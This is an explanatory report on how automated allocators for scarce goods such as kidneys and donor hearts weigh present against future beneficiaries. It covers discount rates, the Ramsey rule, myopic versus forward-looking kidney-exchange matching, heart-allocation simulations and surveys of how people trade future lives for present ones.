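# Asking people to weigh present against future beneficiaries, and using the answers in AI allocation systems

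## Background: allocating over time and weighting future people

Hospitals, aid agencies and governments hand out scarce goods over months and years. Each has to decide how much a person who will need help later counts against a person who needs it now. Take a transplant clinic. A living donor has offered a kidney to anyone who can use it. The surgeons could transplant it this week into a patient who would gain about eight years of life. Or they could ask the donor to wait six months, because patients who would gain about twelve years turn up now and then. (A deceased donor's kidney leaves no such choice, since it keeps for only a day or so: to refuse it for one patient is to pass it to another.)

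Waiting can harm patients. Husain and colleagues studied 280,041 people on the American kidney waiting list. About 30% of the candidates whose clinics had declined at least one kidney on their behalf later died or left the list, according to *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* reports that many of those kidneys went to people with lower priority. Some of these candidates would have died even with a transplant, so waiting did not cause all of these outcomes. Still, the clinic has to weigh the risk of waiting against the better use it hopes for.

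Software now helps with such decisions. According to *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, transplant services are introducing machine-learning tools to help staff decide quickly. Staff want to know, for example, whether a given hospital will accept a given organ. In this report, an allocator is any fully or partly automated system that repeatedly decides who receives a scarce good. It makes the clinic's choice each time, and its decisions imply some weight on later people even if nobody chose one.

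### Who the future beneficiaries are

A future beneficiary is someone whom the good would help later, and that covers people in very different positions.

Some future beneficiaries are already on the transplant waiting list. A patient whose kidneys are failing slowly may be able to wait a year on dialysis while a sicker patient gets a transplant first. The clinic knows the waiting patient's name, blood group and prognosis. The delay is usually months or a few years, and the main risk is that the patient dies or becomes too ill for surgery.

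Some future beneficiaries are healthy today but will fall ill later. Nobody can identify them yet, but a hospital with decent records can estimate their number. When a health service keeps part of a drug stockpile in reserve, it is saving those drugs for these people.

An aid fund that spends only its investment income will one day help people who do not exist now, and its choices may affect how many of them there are and who they are. Economists mostly set these effects aside. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, explains that the standard framework takes population size as given and leaves comparisons between larger and smaller populations to population ethics. This omission does little harm for a kidney allocator, since this month's transplants barely change how many people are born, but it is serious for a fund that pays for contraception or child survival.

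Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting one's own later well-being from discounting the well-being of other people who will be alive later. A patient who takes a mediocre kidney now over a better one next year gives up some of her own later health. If a clinic gives her the kidney and this leaves less for someone who falls ill next year, the loss falls on another person. Her impatience about her own health does not settle how the clinic should treat that other patient.

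### Discount factors and discount rates

The discount factor for a later date is the weight given to a benefit at that date when the same benefit today has weight 1. Greaves defines it as the most that one should give up today to gain one unit at the later date. If an allocator treats rescuing 100 people in ten years as equal to rescuing 82 people now, its ten-year discount factor is 0.82. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the factor falls. A factor of 1 at every date is a reasonable choice, and means that a benefit's timing doesn't affect its weight.

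A small discount rate can reverse a decision. Heilmann (2017), in *Values in Time Discounting*, imagines a government that can protect a piece of the environment today for €40 million or clean it up in ten years for €45 million. Without discounting, protection is cheaper. At 2% a year, the later cost is equivalent to about €37 million today, so cleaning up is cheaper. At 0.5%, it would be equivalent to about €43 million, so protection would be cheaper.

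Two formulas for the factor are common. The exponential form is exp(−rt), where t is the delay in years and r is a constant yearly rate. (Government tables use the nearly identical 1/(1 + r)^t.) The hyperbolic form is 1/(1 + kt). Its yearly rate is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and keeps falling. With k = 5%, the rate is 5% at first, 2.5% after twenty years and under 1% after a hundred.

| Delay in years | Exponential, r = 0.5% | Exponential, r = 2% | Exponential, r = 5% | Hyperbolic, k = 5% |
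|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.819 | 0.607 | 0.667 |
| 30 | 0.861 | 0.549 | 0.223 | 0.400 |
| 50 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.082 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.167 |

The choice of column hardly matters over one year, but over a century the 0.5% factor is ninety times the 5% factor. The hyperbolic column starts close to the 5% column and exceeds the 2% column after about 81 years.

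The shape of the discount curve affects whether a system that replans will keep to its earlier plans. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives the textbook example of a reversal: someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. An allocator can reverse its choice in the same way. Suppose it uses the hyperbolic form with k = 5% and must choose between helping 10 people in year 20 and 12 people in year 25. Today, the 10 people have a weighted value of 5.0 and the 12 people 5.3, so it plans to wait and help the 12. In year 20, the 10 people count in full and the 12 count for only 9.6, so it helps the 10 instead. The passage of time never causes such a reversal under exponential discounting. Under the hyperbolic form, it does so only if the allocator restarts the clock each time it replans. Tying the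 weights to fixed calendar dates would prevent it.

A discount rate can also fall over time for reasons other than impatience. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), the British guidance for officials who compare costs and benefits at different dates, set 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, because nobody knows the right rate for the far future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average of the two discount factors after ten years is 0.756, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.8%. After a hundred years the average is 0.187, which corresponds to 1.7%. At long delays the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the single rate approaches 1%.

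### Reasons for giving a later benefit less weight

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for wanting well-being sooner rather than later. Treating the two as the same causes much confusion, because some reasons for discounting are forecasts, which evidence can correct, and others are moral judgments.

The simplest reason to discount future benefits is that they may never arrive. The donor may withdraw, the patient may die, or a new drug may make the operation pointless, and all of these are matters of forecasting. HM Treasury's guidance allowed a flat 1.0% a year for catastrophic risk, meaning disruptions that an appraisal would not normally include. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that this 1% combined existential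 risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They recommended keeping individual mortality out of the rate and counting obsolescence in the estimate of the benefits themselves. This is good advice for an allocator too, because if its simulation already removes patients who die while waiting, a discount rate that includes the risk of death counts those deaths twice. Heilmann raises the same worry about double counting in climate economics.

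Later people may also be richer or better equipped. An extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and a kidney does less for a patient who has a good alternative treatment. We have to forecast how rich later people will be and what medicine will offer them. How much less an extra £100 should count when it goes to someone richer depends partly on facts about well-being and partly on a moral judgment about inequality.

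Money can earn a return until it is spent. An aid fund that invests £1 million at 2% above inflation has about £1.22 million in real terms after ten years, and can treat 22% more people if the real price of treatment stays the same, though the return is a forecast. A government can base its whole discount rate on what investors earn. Freeman and Groom call this the social opportunity cost approach and use British index-linked bonds to put the risk-free return at about 2%. A kidney in storage, by contrast, earns nothing. Hayden Holmes, a health economics consultant, remarks in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that nobody can trade, save or bank health like money.

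Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Suppose two patients are equally ill, equally well off and equally certain to benefit, but one would benefit in 2027 and the other in 2037. Giving the second patient less weight is a moral judgment that no forecast can settle. Economists and philosophers dispute whether any such discount is justified.

### The Ramsey rule

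Economists usually combine these reasons in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and economist:

SDR = δ + ηg

The social discount rate (SDR) is the rate at which a government or planner discounts future consumption. Delta (δ) is the yearly rate of pure time preference, and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. Eta (η), which British officials write as μ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1%, the well-being from one more pound falls by about η%. With η = 1, an extra pound is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

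The formula follows in a few steps from the standard way of adding up well-being over time, which Greaves sets out. Multiply the well-being of everyone alive at each date by a weight for that date, and sum over all dates. Let the weight be exp(−δt). Let consumption per person start at 1 and grow as exp(gt), and let one more pound be worth c^(−η) to a person who consumes c. An extra pound at date t then counts, relative to an extra pound today, for

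exp(−δt) × [exp(gt)]^(−η) = exp(−(δ + ηg)t)

and this is exponential discounting at the rate δ + ηg.

With δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 1.5%, the rate is 0.5% + 1 × 1.5% = 2%. After thirty years people are about 1.57 times as rich, so an extra pound does about 64% as much good as it does today. Multiplying that by 0.86 for pure time preference gives 0.55, the thirty-year figure in the 2% column of the table.

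Heilmann argues that, of the three inputs, only g is a fairly straightforward scientific forecast. In practice, δ often combines a moral judgment with a risk estimate, and η has to represent attitudes to risk, inequality between places and inequality between dates at once.

Official rates include terms that are not in Ramsey's formula. The old British rate of 3.5% was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for catastrophic risk and 2.0% for growing wealth. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, cut g to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875%. After comparing this with other evidence, including bond yields, they settled on 2% and added 1% for the risk of a typical public project. The University of York (2026) reported that the government lowered its headline rate to 3% in autumn 2026.

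### Why lives take the smaller number

In the worked case, the 2% applies to consumption, mostly because an extra pound matters less to richer people. An extra year of life does not matter less because the person living it has a higher income, so the ηg term drops out and only the 0.5% applies to welfare or lives. HM Treasury's February guidance followed this reasoning when it set a separate rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life, which left out the 2.0% for growing wealth and kept pure time preference and catastrophic risk. After thirty years, its discount factor was 0.64 for health and 0.36 for everything else.

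Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate, but their method need not change the answer. They would convert health into money at each date, let the money value of health rise as people get richer, and discount at the ordinary rate. In the worked case, if the value of health rises by 1.5% a year and the discount rate is 2%, the weight on a year of life still falls by only 0.5% a year. It is a mistake to apply the ordinary rate without also raising the value of health. A developer who takes the 3% headline rate from a government manual and applies it directly to lives gives a person saved in thirty years a weight of about 0.41, compared with 0.86 under pure time preference of 0.5%.

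How much the discount rate matters depends on the delay. In the donated kidney example, suppose the kidney is lost if no patient who would gain twelve years arrives in time. At a discount rate of 0.5%, waiting six months is the better choice if the chance of such a patient arriving is above 67%. At 5%, the threshold is 68%, so the clinic's forecast matters far more than its discount rate. The rate matters much more for an aid fund choosing between saving 8 lives today and trying to save 12 in thirty years. At 0.5%, the fund should wait if the later programme has at least a 77% chance of working. At 5%, it should not wait even if success is certain.

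An allocator's designers have to forecast who will arrive, when, and how much the good would help them. An allocator that plans only for the people now waiting skips this step, and can serve later patients badly even if its designers care about both groups equally. The designers also have to determine how much weight a later benefit should carry after accounting for the forecast. They then have to build both the forecast and the weight into the objective that the system maximises each time it decides.

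## Why allocators that ignore future arrivals do worse

Much of the research on allocators that plan only for the people now waiting concerns kidney exchange, a way of trading donors between patients.

### Kidney exchange

Patients whose kidneys fail need either a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood for twelve or more hours a week. Anderson, Ashlagi and Gamarnik (2012), in *A dynamic model of kidney exchange programs*, note that transplant patients live longer and better than those on dialysis, and that a healthy person can live safely with one kidney. Many patients therefore have a relative or friend willing to give one, but often the kidney doesn't suit them. Patients with blood type O can take only a type O kidney, type A patients can take A or O, type B patients can take B or O, and type AB patients can take any. Some patients, called highly sensitised, also carry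 antibodies against most other people's tissue, so very few donors suit them.

Kidney exchange starts from these incompatible patient-donor pairs. In a swap, the donor in each of two pairs gives a kidney to the patient in the other. Three pairs can trade in a ring. Kahng (2016), in *Timing Objectives in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, explains that surgeons must perform all the operations in a ring at once, since a donor whose own patient already has a kidney could back out. The exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) in the United States therefore allows at most three pairs in a ring. Chains can be much longer. A chain begins with a donor who wants nothing in return and gives a kidney to the patient in one pair. That pair's donor then gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so a donor who withdraws ends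 the chain but leaves no patient worse off than before.

An exchange keeps a pool of such pairs and regularly runs a program that picks the best set of swaps, rings and chains. Dickerson and Sandholm, who had run the computing side of a large national exchange, reported in *FutureMatch* (2015) that exchanges typically planned only for the pairs then in the pool, an approach economists call myopic.

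Designers had decent reasons for ignoring future arrivals. Early theory took the pool as fixed. Ünver (2010), in *Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, observed that the matching methods he had helped to design did not deal with how the pool changes, although the people setting up exchanges kept asking how often to run them. Finding the best set of trades is also a hard computing problem even in a fixed pool, once rings of three are allowed. Awasthi and Sandholm tried to look ahead by simulating many possible futures before each decision, but Kahng recounts that the number of futures grew too fast for pools of realistic size.

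### What one myopic decision can cost

Suppose a living donor will give a kidney to anyone and is willing to wait a month. An easy-to-match patient in the pool could take it today. If she waits, she has a 90% chance of getting another donor next month. A hard-to-match patient has an 80% chance of joining the pool next month, and only this donor suits him.

A myopic allocator has one kidney and one patient in front of it, so it makes the match and saves one person. An allocator that keeps the donor for the second patient saves 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 people in expectation. (If he never turns up, she could have this kidney after all, which would raise the total to 1.72. The simpler figure leaves that out.)

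Both patients count equally in this sum. The myopic allocator gets the decision wrong even with a discount factor of 1, because its calculation leaves out the second patient. Raising the weight on later patients has no effect if the system has no estimate of them to multiply.

An allocator that forecasts arrivals would still hold the donor even if it gave people who have not yet arrived only a fifth of the weight of patients in the pool. Holding the donor would be worth 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.06, compared with 1 for matching today. Matching today would become the better choice only if the weight fell below an eighth. So a forecasting system with a strong bias towards present patients would serve the hard-to-match patient better than an impartial system without a forecast.

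Holding the donor means that a known patient, the one already in the pool, gives up a certain transplant and faces a 10% risk of having none, for the sake of someone nobody has met. Her doctors might reasonably object, and the figure of 1.7 is not an answer to their objection. The case for holding also depends heavily on the forecast. If the second patient had only a 10% chance of arriving, the two choices would tie.

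### Greedy and Patient matching

Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan (2014), in *Dynamic Matching Market Design*, calculated the value of waiting across a whole market. In their model, participants arrive at random, at an average rate of m per unit of time. In kidney exchange, each participant is a patient-donor pair. Participants stay for a random time, averaging one unit, before they die, become too ill or leave for some other reason. Any two can trade with probability d/m. If the planner matched nobody, the pool would settle at around m participants, each with an average of d possible partners, so d measures how well connected the market is.

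They compare two simple rules. The Greedy algorithm tries to match all participants the moment they arrive, with any compatible partner in the pool. The Patient algorithm leaves everyone in the pool until somebody is about to leave, and then matches that person with a random compatible partner. The loss is the share of participants who leave unmatched. In a large market that runs for a long time, and with d of at least 2:

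loss under Greedy ≥ 1/(2d + 1)

loss under Patient ≤ ½ · exp(−d/2)

The Patient bound comes from the size of the pool, which stays between about m/2 and m. Someone about to leave therefore has at least m/2 possible partners, each compatible with probability d/m. The chance that none is compatible is at most (1 − d/m)^(m/2), which is no more than exp(−d/2). The bound has an extra factor of ½ because about half of the participants are matched earlier, as partners for others who are about to leave.

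The Greedy algorithm keeps a much smaller pool, and no two people in it can trade with each other, since the algorithm would already have matched them. Someone who is about to leave therefore has no one in the pool to trade with.

| Average number of possible partners, d | Greedy loses at least | Greedy loses at most | Patient loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 14% | 4.1% |
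| 10 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 0.34% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 0.0023% |

Akbarpour and colleagues illustrate the gap with a market in which 1,000 participants arrive each period and stay for one period on average. Any two participants can trade with probability 1/50, so d = 20. About a million people pass through over 1,000 periods. Under Greedy, at least 23,800 of them leave without trading, compared with at most 23 under Patient.

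Greedy still matches more than 96% of participants in that market, despite the thousandfold gap. When d is 2, the guaranteed gap between the two rules nearly vanishes.

The planner in this model gives every participant the same weight, whenever they arrive, and discounts only the time each person spends waiting. Even with that discount, Patient is guaranteed to do at least as well as Greedy if d is at least 7 and the discount rate per average stay is at most 1/(2d). With d = 20 and an average stay of a year, that limit is 2.5% a year. At somewhat higher rates, the planner can use a compromise that gives each participant a random timer and tries to match them when it rings, or earlier if they are about to leave. In a market with 1,000 new patients a year and d = 20, Akbarpour and colleagues calculate that this rule could match people in under six months on average and lose at most 13% as many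 patients as Greedy does.

The benefit of waiting depends on knowing who is about to leave. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can bring the loss below 1/(2d + 1), however much computing power it has, and Greedy is already close to the best possible. The knowledge also doesn't help a planner who never waits, because the pool then holds no partners for the urgent cases.

This information is sometimes available in medicine. Akbarpour and colleagues cite the MELD score, which predicts whether a patient with chronic liver disease will die within three months. In other markets, only the participants know how urgent their case is, and they may exaggerate. The proposed remedy is to give anyone who reports an emergency a single attempt at a match and never to match them again if it fails. In a large market, honesty is then close to the best strategy for people who are not too impatient. But it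 seems very unlikely that a hospital would remove a living patient from its list under this rule.

### When matching at once does as well or better

Other models favour Greedy, and the reason is usually easy to find in their assumptions.

Kahng describes a later model by Anderson and colleagues in which one pair arrives at each step, nobody ever leaves without a match, and the aim is to keep the average wait short. Greedy matching is then close to optimal, because delaying a trade adds to the wait and cannot save anyone. The kinds of trade on offer matter much more in this model than their timing. If the chance that one pair's donor suits another pair's patient falls tenfold, the average wait grows about a hundredfold with swaps alone, about thirtyfold if rings of three are also allowed, and only tenfold once the exchange also uses chains. Ünver's model, which also has no departures, supports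 greedy matching for swaps too.

That assumption removes the main danger in real kidney exchange, which is that patients die or become too ill for a transplant. *Matching in Dynamic Imbalanced Markets* (Ashlagi, Nikzad and Strack, 2019) includes departures and still favors Greedy. In its model, most pairs are hard to match and cannot trade with each other, while the rest are easy to match. As the market grows, hard-to-match pairs accumulate in the pool, so each easy-to-match pair finds a hard-to-match partner almost as soon as it arrives. There is no need to hold a donor for a hard-to-match patient who may arrive next month, because many are already waiting.

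The other important assumption is that the chance that two pairs are compatible stays the same as the market grows. In the model of Akbarpour and colleagues, this chance shrinks, so each participant has only d possible partners even in a huge market. Ashlagi and colleagues give a good argument that their own model describes kidney exchange better. In data on 4,132 real pairs, about 92% had at least one compatible partner, yet the best possible set of swaps covered only around 60% of a large pool. They prove that a model with a single type of participant cannot reproduce both results as the pool grows.

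They then simulated the rules with 1,364 pairs from the National Kidney Registry, an American exchange that receives about one pair a day. Unmatched pairs left after an average of 360 days.

| Rule | Share of pairs matched | Average days in the pool, all pairs | Average days to a match, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.1% | 204 | 92 |
| Patient | 43.9% | 279 | 198 |
| Monthly batches | 41.5% | 209 | 115 |

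Patient matches eight more pairs per thousand, or about three a year at this arrival rate, but the average pair spends an extra 75 days in the pool, often with the patient on dialysis. Patient also requires perfect warning of departures, which no exchange has. Monthly batches do worse than Greedy on every measure, so running the program less often is a poor way to plan ahead. At the time of the study, the registry searched every day and UNOS twice a week, while the British and Dutch programmes ran every three months. The simulations covered only swaps and assumed that every match led to a transplant.

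When a new arrival could trade with several pairs, this version of Greedy picks a hard-to-match one. It never delays a match, but its choice relies on a rough forecast that easy-to-match pairs will get other chances. Ashlagi and colleagues have shown that waiting brings little benefit in such a market, but not that an exchange can ignore the future when it decides whom to match.

Greedy can also do well in a thin market, where few people are waiting at any one time. *Superiority of Instantaneous Decisions in Thin Dynamic Matching Markets* (Bäumler, Bullinger and colleagues, 2022) uses the same single type of participant and sparse compatibility as Akbarpour and colleagues, and changes only how long people stay. If everyone stays for at least one unit of time, the loss under Greedy is at most exp(−d/(2 ln 2)), or about one participant in 1.8 million when d = 20.

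The difference comes from people who leave soon after they arrive. Akbarpour and colleagues assume that a participant is as likely to leave on the first day as on any later day. With an average stay of a year, about 5% of participants are due to leave within the first 18 days, before many possible partners have arrived. When everyone is guaranteed a stay, a reasonable number of newcomers arrive before anyone has to leave.

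Bäumler and colleagues consider a minimum stay realistic and suggest that a market could encourage one with an entry or cancellation fee, but a fee can't prevent patients from leaving because they die. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the minimum stay gets shorter. With a minimum stay of a tenth of a unit and d = 20, the bound allows Greedy to lose 24% of participants, which is too loose to be useful.

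An exchange can combine the two rules. Kahng simulated a mixture that first matches as many of the people about to die as possible, then everyone else who can trade. At each death rate, it made about as many matches as the better of Greedy and Patient, with waits about as short as Greedy's. Greedy clearing leaves no possible swap in the pool, so the mixture's advantage over Greedy must come from giving each newcomer the most urgent partner. The simulated markets were small, with only 100 arrivals per run, and the mixture still requires knowing who is about to die.

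*A Learning-Based Hybrid Decision Framework for Matching Systems with User Departure Detection* (Zhou, Zhu and Shen, 2026) instead describes a system that switches between the Greedy and Patient rules. The system records how long people stay during one period, fits a distribution to the data, and uses a small neural network to choose the rule for the next period. The operator sets how many lost matches to accept in return for shorter waits. Greedy tends to do better when many people stay a long time, and Patient when most leave quickly and a few long stays pull up the average, even if the average is the same in both cases. The method assumes that departures in the next period will resemble those in the last one.

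### Potentials, weighted myopia and FutureMatch

Greedy and Patient match people at different times, but both choose among compatible partners at random or by a simple priority. An exchange can also plan ahead in how it chooses partners. *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2012) does this by giving each type of pair or donor a potential, a number estimating how useful it will be for later matches. A type O donor who wants nothing in return has a high potential because they could start a long chain, while a pair whose patient needs a type O kidney has a low one.

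The program then lowers the value of any transplant that uses up high potentials. If every transplant is worth 1, a transplant from pair a to pair b gets the weight

w = 1 − ½(pₐ + p_b)

where pₐ and p_b are the potentials of the two pairs. Suppose that two easy-to-match pairs have potentials of 0.6 each and a hard-to-match pair has 0.1. A swap between the easy pairs contains two transplants with a weight of 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. A swap between an easy pair and the hard one scores 1.3. An ordinary myopic program would be indifferent, since each swap gives two people a kidney. The adjusted program prefers the swap with the hard-to-match pair and keeps the other easy pair for later.

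At each run, weighted myopia searches for the best set of trades in the current pool, accounting for the future only through the weights. This makes it nearly as quick as ordinary myopic matching. In experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, it matched more patients than the existing practice did and handled exchanges orders of magnitude larger than the earlier method of simulating futures could.

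FutureMatch extends the idea to goals other than the number of transplants. It works in four steps:

1. A panel of experts states the objective. They might want as many transplants as possible, the longest total life for the transplanted kidneys, or a count that gives extra weight to children and highly sensitised patients.
2. The system learns from past cases how well each possible match would serve that objective. Dickerson and Sandholm used all living-donor transplants in the United States since 1987.
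3. The system learns the potentials offline. There are twenty of them: one for each of the sixteen combinations of patient and donor blood type, and one for each blood type of a donor who comes without a patient. A search program proposes a set of twenty numbers, runs a simulated exchange with them, scores the outcome against the objective, and tries again.
4. At each run of the real exchange, the program multiplies the value of every possible transplant by (1 − potential of the donor's side − potential of the patient's side) and finds the best set of trades with these new values.

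The earlier example with the two patients shows how the last step works. Matching today is worth 1. The donor's potential is 0.8, the chance of saving the hard-to-match patient next month, and the waiting patient's potential is 0.9. The adjusted value is 1 − 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.7, the difference between saving 1 person today and saving an expected 1.7 by waiting. Because the value is negative, the program does not make the match. Real potentials are averages over a blood type, so they cannot reflect an individual patient's chances this closely.

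According to Kahng, most matches fall through. FutureMatch can also account for this by multiplying the value of a ring by the chance that every transplant in it goes ahead. If each transplant has a 70% chance, a ring of three counts as 3 × 0.7³, or about 1.03 transplants, barely more than the 2 × 0.7², or 0.98, from a swap.

On data from a working exchange, FutureMatch scored higher than myopic matching on the chosen objective. Dickerson and Sandholm also gave FutureMatch objectives that favoured disadvantaged patients and sacrificed some efficiency, while the myopic program optimised for efficiency alone. FutureMatch still scored higher on efficiency, so in that comparison, ignoring future arrivals reduced efficiency more than favouring disadvantaged patients did.

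Kahng points out that FutureMatch separates ends from means, which experts often conflate. A panel might say that type O donors should go to type O patients when its real goal is more transplants over time. Under FutureMatch, the panel sets the goal and the search program calculates the potentials. A moral weight on later patients, or a target for waiting times, would be part of the goal. The potentials measure only how useful someone is likely to be for later matches, not how much that person matters. Patients with a high potential may still wait longer because of it, and Kahng reports that doctors are not always willing to let them.

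### Heart transplants

A donor heart has to reach its recipient within hours, so a planner can rarely hold one for a future patient. The planner usually has to choose among the patients now waiting, and that choice affects who is left when the next heart arrives. In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from UNOS records to test how much it helps to plan for later hearts. The simulator uses separate models to predict whether a hospital will accept an offered heart, how long the transplant will last, and how long the patient would live without it.

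The myopic policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The American policy introduced in 2018 sorts patients into tiers by medical urgency, distance and blood type, then ranks them within each tier by time on the waiting list. In a simulation covering the first three months of 2019, the myopic policy gained an average of 1,533 life years a month, compared with 1,017 for the American policy.

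Neither policy forecasts arrivals, so foresight does not explain the gap between them. Anagnostides and colleagues also tested a version of the American policy that excludes transplants with a negative predicted benefit and breaks ties by predicted benefit. It averaged 1,449 life years, closing more than four fifths of the gap.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the American policy, which aims mainly to keep the sickest patients from dying on the waiting list. The simulator scores every policy with the same predictions that the myopic policy maximises, so any patient whose benefit the models overestimate counts as a success. Those predictions are weak. When two patients' outcomes can be compared, the model of transplant survival correctly predicts whose transplant will last longer 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

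Anagnostides and colleagues then added potentials for the four blood types. An AB patient can take a heart of any blood type, so it is sometimes better to give a type O heart to a type O patient, even if an AB patient would gain slightly more from it. Between April and December 2019, this policy gained about 31 more life years a month than the myopic one, an improvement of 1.6%, and it did better in eight of the nine months.

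They also tried allocating hearts in batches of up to five, since brain-dead donors can remain stable on life support for a day or two. Over the first three months of the year, this gained another 20 to 57 life years a month compared with allocating each heart immediately. Batches of two or three did worse than no batching in some months.

Other changes made far more difference. If hospitals accepted every heart they were offered, life years gained would rise by about 23%. Extending the maximum distance between donor and hospital from 500 to 1,000 nautical miles would add roughly 20%.

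Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, looked for better potentials. They first computed what a planner would have done if it had known in advance every donor and every change in each patient's health. They then trained the potentials so that a policy without that knowledge would rank patients as the planner did. The most elaborate version was a neural network with 34 inputs, including the mix of blood types on the waiting list.

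To get enough training data from the first three months of 2019, Zilberstein and colleagues created many artificial histories by shuffling when real patients and donors arrived, while keeping the course of each patient's illness intact. They tested the policies on what actually happened from April to December. The comparison included a points system that American officials were considering for hearts, which ranks patients by a weighted sum of factors such as urgency and waiting time. The officials had not yet set the weights, so the researchers used the ones that performed best in training.

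| Policy | Life years gained per month | Share of omniscient total |
|---|---|---|
| Current American policy | 1,422 | 41% |
| Proposed points system | 2,354 | 68% |
| Myopic, largest predicted gain | 3,280 | 94% |
| Best learned potentials | 3,302 | 95% |
| Omniscient planner | 3,475 | 100% |

Zilberstein and colleagues accurately describe their policy as near-optimal, since it reaches 95% of the omniscient total, but the myopic policy already reaches 94%. The potentials add 22 life years a month, which closes about a ninth of the gap between the myopic policy and perfect foresight. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap a real policy could close, because some of it depends on events that no one could predict.

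The totals themselves are not very reliable. For the same nine months, the myopic policy yielded 1,954 life years a month in the earlier study and 3,280 in this one, although both studies assumed that hospitals accepted every heart and limited the distance to 1,000 nautical miles. Part of the difference may be because the earlier study used median survival and this one used expected survival. Both studies found a small advantage for potentials over myopic matching.

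Foresight probably adds so little here because hearts are so scarce. Whoever receives today's heart, there will almost always be another patient who would gain a great deal from tomorrow's. Losses like those in the two-patient example occur only when a particular patient misses the only organ that suits them. Patients with blood type O come closest to that situation, because they can take only type O hearts, which patients of every other blood type can also take. They had the lowest transplant rate under every policy that Zilberstein and colleagues tested.

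## How many future lives people trade for one life now

An allocator needs a weight for the people it could help later, as well as a forecast, and its designers may want to know what weight the public would choose. One way to find out is to ask people how many people helped later would be as good as a given number helped now, which is called a person trade-off.

People seem to find it easier to choose between numbers of lives than to answer abstract questions. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes interviews in which people felt unable to say how much they valued lives in the far future, but felt able to choose between saving 1 life today and some larger number in 500 years.

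### The pollution question

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, report telephone surveys of more than 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. Courts were also considering how to weigh present lives against future ones at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency had discounted the future costs of its asbestos rules but counted a life saved in 25 years the same as a life saved immediately. An appeals court overturned the rules in October 1991, partly for this reason, according to Resources for the Future, the research institute where Cropper and Portney worked.

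The interviewer explained that, without new programmes, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then asked which programme the respondent would choose.

The interviewer then asked a follow-up question that made the rejected programme more attractive. The number of lives B would save went up if the respondent had chosen A and down if they had chosen B. The new number varied at random across households.

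The delay varied too. In Maryland, half of the households heard about lives saved in 25 years and half about lives saved in 100. A national survey used 5 and 10 years. A survey around Washington, D.C. started at 50 years. Its follow-up question kept the number of lives the same and changed the delay, to 100 years for people who had chosen the future and to 25 for people who had chosen the present.

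The programmes are vague on purpose, because in early tests with real examples, like burning hazardous waste, people reacted to details such as the incinerator. The share of people choosing the later programme didn't rise when that programme saved more lives.

### From choices to a trade-off ratio

Suppose that saving X people now is worth aX to a respondent, and saving Y people later is worth bY. She chooses the present programme if aX > bY, or equivalently if

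z = b/a < X/Y

Here z is her discount factor for lives, and 1/z is the number of later lives she would trade for one life now.

A choice between saving X lives now and Y lives in 25 years shows whether a respondent's z, the value she places on a later life relative to a life now, is above or below X/Y. If she prefers 100 lives now to 200 in 25 years, her z is below 0.5. If she then switches when the later programme saves 1,000, her z is above 0.1, so she requires between 2 and 10 later lives for each life now. Asking how many later lives she considers equal to 100 now would give her exact ratio, but Cropper and colleagues asked for two choices instead because people find choices easier to answer.

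Across many respondents, the share who choose the present at a given X/Y is the share whose z is below it. Each number of lives therefore gives one point on the distribution, and the median is where the choices split evenly. With a delay of 25 years, 68% chose 100 lives now over 200 later, 51% chose them over 500, and 38% still chose them over 4,000. At the other end, about 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Subtracting each share from the next gives the whole spread:

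| Lives in 25 years required for one life now | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | about 10% |
| 1 to 2 | about 22% |
| 2 to 5 | 17% |
| 5 to 40 | 13% |
| More than 40 | 38% |

The median is 6, but very few people gave answers close to it. It is near the bottom of a wide bracket that contains only 13% of respondents. If another 12% had still chosen to save lives now when the alternative was saving 4,000 lives in the future, the median would have been 40.

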